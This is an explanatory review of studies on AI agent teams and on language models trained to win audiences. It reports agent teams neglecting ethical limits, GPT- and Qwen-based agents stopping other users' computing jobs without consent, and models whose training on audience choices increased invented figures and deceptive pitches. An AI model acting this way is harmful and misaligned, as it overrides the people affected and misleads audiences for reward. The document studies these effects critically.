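Dividing a task can also cause a team to neglect an objective that a single agent would have respected. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, the agents wrote business proposals for situations based on real US enforcement actions, such as a bank that wanted to increase its profits. In the other two, they wrote software, including a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

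On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. The researchers measured ethics mainly by how well the proposals followed the published principles used to train the model. The transcripts suggest that agents working on a narrow part of the task overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole task. Agents that objected had little effect. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

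Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. With Claude Opus 4.1, the gap on a seven-point scale was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human reviewers who did not know which proposals came from teams found a similar gap.

Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to make business goals and ethics conflict, so part of the ethical loss may be a trade-off. The experiment doesn't show that a team could have behaved more ethically without worse business results. But nobody had asked the teams to give ethics less weight, and adding reviewers did not close the gap. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), looks for changes that would make teams behave like the single agent. It warns that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on others.

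### Agents that serve different users

Goals conflict more directly when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The coordinator faced the same competing requests, so a team's additional losses came from dividing those requests among agents.

In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. The best possible value already accounts for the limited budget, so neither shortfall was a trade-off. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

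Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With 4 or 8 users, these teams outperformed the coordinator, even though each agent still served its own user. Much of the loss therefore came from having no agent to set priorities.

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore harm another user and still improve the group's result, so a developer who looked only at the total score would miss the harm.

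In a second test, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator succeeded 85% of the time. Missing information explains only part of this gap. In 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the booking had them when it last acted.

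The researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, these instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The researchers report results with these instructions only for teams, so a coordinator given the same instructions might do just as well.

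Communication mattered more when agents placed a group food order or booked a trip. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order was sent this request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% without the rule.

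Agents that could see the request still failed to honour it in about a third or more of runs, and in most runs at least one agent made a change that went against it. The study doesn't establish whether those changes caused the failures. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a team lead or extra instructions may not be available when agents from different users share a workspace that nobody designed for them.

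## Language models trained to win buyers, voters and readers

Agents that serve different users can still gain by coordinating. Sellers, political candidates and publishers have less reason to coordinate when they compete for the same audience, because each wins at the others' expense. A company might train a language model only on how well the model wins over that audience, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training GPT-4o. Accuracy then affects the reward only if the audience notices it.

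### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

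The model had instructions to be honest as well as to succeed. For example, it had to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", but the reward did not measure whether the post was accurate.

GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, some of them fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote some thoughts and then chose one of the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't compare a claim with its source.

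El and Zou tried two training methods:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for each item and learns to reproduce the one that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.
- Text feedback adds a second exercise, in which the model learns to predict what each character thought of the messages. This can teach it which parts of a message worked.

GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harm. In speeches and posts, it counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation. This rule catches an invented death toll but misses an invented quotation, and it also flags true figures that came from elsewhere. GPT-4o also checked speeches for populist phrases and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. In sales pitches, it looked for practices that US consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive.

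### More wins and more invented numbers

El and Zou summarise their results as a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the original model, so 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of the time. The increases in harm are relative to the original rates, most of which were low. In this table, "harmful" means deceptive pitches for sales and disinformation for the other tasks:

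| Task and model | Harmful before training | Wins, rejection fine-tuning | Harmful | Wins, text feedback | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 50.1% | 1.4% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 52.4% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 54.2% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
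| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 52.8% | 6.6% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

For both sales and elections, the summary pairs the gain from one training run with the increase in harm from another. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The run with the 4.9-point gain in elections increased disinformation by 26.2%, not 22.3%, so the summary makes the election result look slightly better than it was.

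The social media figures come from a single run, in which Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. That increase is too large to dismiss as chance. A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the spurious precision of "188.6%", and with counts this small, "almost tripled" would be more appropriate.

The increase is also larger than the audience's choices alone would explain. If a post with an invented number always beat one without, picking the winner of each pair could at most double the share of such posts in the training data, from 1.7% to 3.3%. One of El and Zou's examples suggests that the model may also have learned to include more figures, and so got more of them wrong. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, the original model gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning it correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and after text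 feedback it reported 80.

The evidence that training made sales pitches more deceptive is much weaker. With text feedback, Llama's flagged pitches rose from about 23 to 27. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the original and trained models had the same rate in two of those checks, so the reported 14.0% increase comes entirely from the other one.

The number of speeches flagged for disinformation rose by 13 to 16 in each of the four runs. Populist phrases were already common before training, and the share of Qwen's speeches containing them rose from 27% to 30%. El and Zou count populism as a harm, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

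### Popularity without more harm

Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. With text feedback, the share containing invented numbers fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The models' average gains were mostly at least as large as before, but harm increased less consistently. Across two models, two training methods and five kinds of harm, 13 of the 20 measurements rose, compared with 18 for the original audience. Populist phrases and deceptive pitches still increased in every run, while disinformation in speeches was unchanged on average.

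In one of these runs, Llama won 55.1% of social media contests after rejection fine-tuning. Its rate of invented numbers fell from 5.9% to 4.4%, and it encouraged dangerous acts slightly less. At least in this setting, a model could become more popular without becoming more harmful on either measure.

The harms that GPT-4o detected also seem to explain fairly little of the gains with the original audience. Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales came with a 0.3-point increase in deceptive pitches. Even if each additional deceptive pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only about 0.3 points of the gain. By the same calculation, detected harms account for at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts. Most of each gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. If it was livelier writing,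 developers could keep most of the benefit by discarding messages with invented claims.

### How far to trust the simulation

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in simulation. The paper treats these choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result, because each person made about 25 of them and the same 49 pairs came up repeatedly.

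This suggests that the popularity gains carry over to people, but it is weak evidence about the harms. The participants could not find out that a claim was false, and the model tested was the one whose deceptive pitches had barely increased. Real customers return products and write bad reviews. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication because they know things the simulated audience does not. But people may increasingly let AI agents shop for them, and then an audience of language models would be realistic.

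The automated checks for harm are another weakness. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on only 20 examples for each kind of harm, half of them harmful. GPT-4o missed two of the ten deceptive pitches and four of the ten posts that encouraged dangerous acts. It made no mistakes on the ten honest pitches, but a check that wrongly flags 2% of honest pitches would probably also get all ten right. On 1,024 honest pitches, such a check would raise about 20 false alarms, nearly as many as the total number of pitches GPT-4o flagged for the original Llama.

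The experiment also provides no evidence about harm from much larger models. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and raised its sales win rate by up to 8.1 points with the original audience, but they don't report whether it became more deceptive. OpenAI's system blocked the election training on safety grounds but allowed the sales and social media training.

### Why an unrewarded quality can fall

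Economists studied a similar problem in human work long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores or encourage curiosity, but a school can base a bonus only on the scores.

Suppose the teacher spends a hours on test preparation and b hours on curiosity. The teacher is happy to work 10 hours in total, and working more or less than that has a personal cost of ½(a + b − 10)². With a fixed salary, the teacher works 10 hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the school can ask for five hours on each. If the school now pays a bonus of 2 for each hour of test preparation, the teacher maximises

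2a − ½(a + b − 10)².

The best choice is a = 12 and b = 0. The bonus adds two hours of work in total but eliminates the five hours spent on curiosity. Any bonus, however small, has this effect, because an hour on either task takes the same effort from the teacher but only one task earns the bonus. If both tasks are essential, the school does best to pay a fixed salary and no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest assigning hard-to-measure tasks to separate workers. Similarly, a company could have its sales pitches checked by another agent that isn't rewarded for sales.

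A language model writing a post has limited space, and the most appealing version of a story may not be the most accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this kind of competition. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

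They prove that if the agent keeps improving its reward until it settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. This would increase the reward, so the agent could not have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value to people is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. No attribute can fall below 0. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, which start at 3 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each (the starting values are invented).

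| | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 each | 6.4 each | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

People benefit at first because the system corrects an imbalance, but after that each further gain in the reward harms them more than it helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their total benefit eventually falls below any given level under two further conditions: any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward can get bad enough.

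These assumptions are strong, and El and Zou's experiment doesn't clearly meet them. Their models trained for only one pass through the data, far from the end point the theorem describes. A post's accuracy also needn't compete with its appeal. Under the covariance law, a small amount of training lowers accuracy only if the messages the audience prefers tend to be less accurate. Llama's posts may have improved because its audience preferred the accurate ones. Accuracy can therefore fall when it is left out of the reward, but it won't necessarily do so.

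Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. Developers can require the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. For a news post, this could mean rejecting every version with a number that isn't in the article. This is harder for attributes nobody has thought to list. Developers can also keep updating the reward to include the attributes that currently matter most. In the recommendation example, they would add diversity and well-being before these had fallen too far. This second remedy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

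Human workers often observe limits that aren't in their contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people naturally count it against an action if their community considers it wrong, and that developers will need to build technical tools for AI to do the same. El and Zou made a simple attempt at this by instructing models to stay faithful to the facts, but invented numbers still increased.

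### What a rival adds

A company with no competitors could also gain by misleading buyers. Competition means a company loses more sales if it doesn't exaggerate, because customers who prefer an exaggerated pitch go to the rival.

Suppose two sellers split the market evenly when both are honest or both exaggerate, and a seller who exaggerates wins 56% of buyers from an honest rival. Exaggerating also costs a seller the equivalent of 3 points in returned products and fines. These are one seller's results after subtracting that cost:

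| | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 44 |
| Exaggerates | 53 | 47 |

Exaggerating gets a seller 3 points more than honesty, whatever the rival does. But if both sellers exaggerate, each gets 47 instead of 50, and buyers get worse information. A seller that then became honest alone would get only 44. If exaggerating took more than 6 points off a seller's result, honesty would be the better choice for both. This is an argument for enforcing consumer protection law, and El and Zou call for incentives that make companies bear the social costs of their models.

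The title of El and Zou's paper refers to this kind of trap. According to Language Log, they took the name Moloch from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses the ancient god, associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of races to the bottom.

El and Zou's experiment doesn't show such a race. Each model learned from contests between two of its own messages, and the main tests compared it with its original version. They did not train rivals against each other over many rounds to see whether deception kept growing, or compare this training with a version that had no competition. Their results suggest how the gains could disappear while the harm remains. If two publishers both used the Qwen model trained with text feedback, each would get half of the likes again, but 4.8% of their posts would contain invented numbers, up from 1.7%.

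### Engagement on Twitter

Real people's reactions already shaped what social media users saw. In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they wanted.

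In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and rated the emotions in each one, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

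In the preprint of the study, Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations, which compare an effect with the normal variation between tweets:

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

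Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking showed them, even though earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. This is evidence that a system can raise engagement without giving people more of what they say they value.

The researchers also built a third timeline from the collected tweets, using those each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, so tweets that were less hostile were available. But it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's politics. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make timelines less hostile but more politically one-sided.

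The study did not change anyone's feed, so it can't show how the third timeline would affect engagement, or whether months of angrier tweets change people's politics. A platform might give up less than it expects to get some of the improvement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in rankings can make users more likely to keep coming back.

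Twitter's ranking selected from posts that people had written, whereas El and Zou's models wrote new ones. El and Zou's simulated audience also wrote down their thoughts before choosing, which is closer to answering a survey than to lingering on an annoying tweet. A model trained on real clicks could therefore learn worse behaviour than theirs did, although real readers might also catch more of its mistakes.

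*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in the X feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024. The study used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed, and compared these with the values that users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were opposite. Posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' values, but the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

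Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. Users tended to like and repost content that matched their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was about −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so an angry reply could lead the algorithm to show a user more of what angered them.

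If this explanation is right, X could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight. The evidence is thin, because only about 65 of the 961 engagement events that the researchers analysed (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the cause still needs to be tested in a larger experiment. X could run one by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users.
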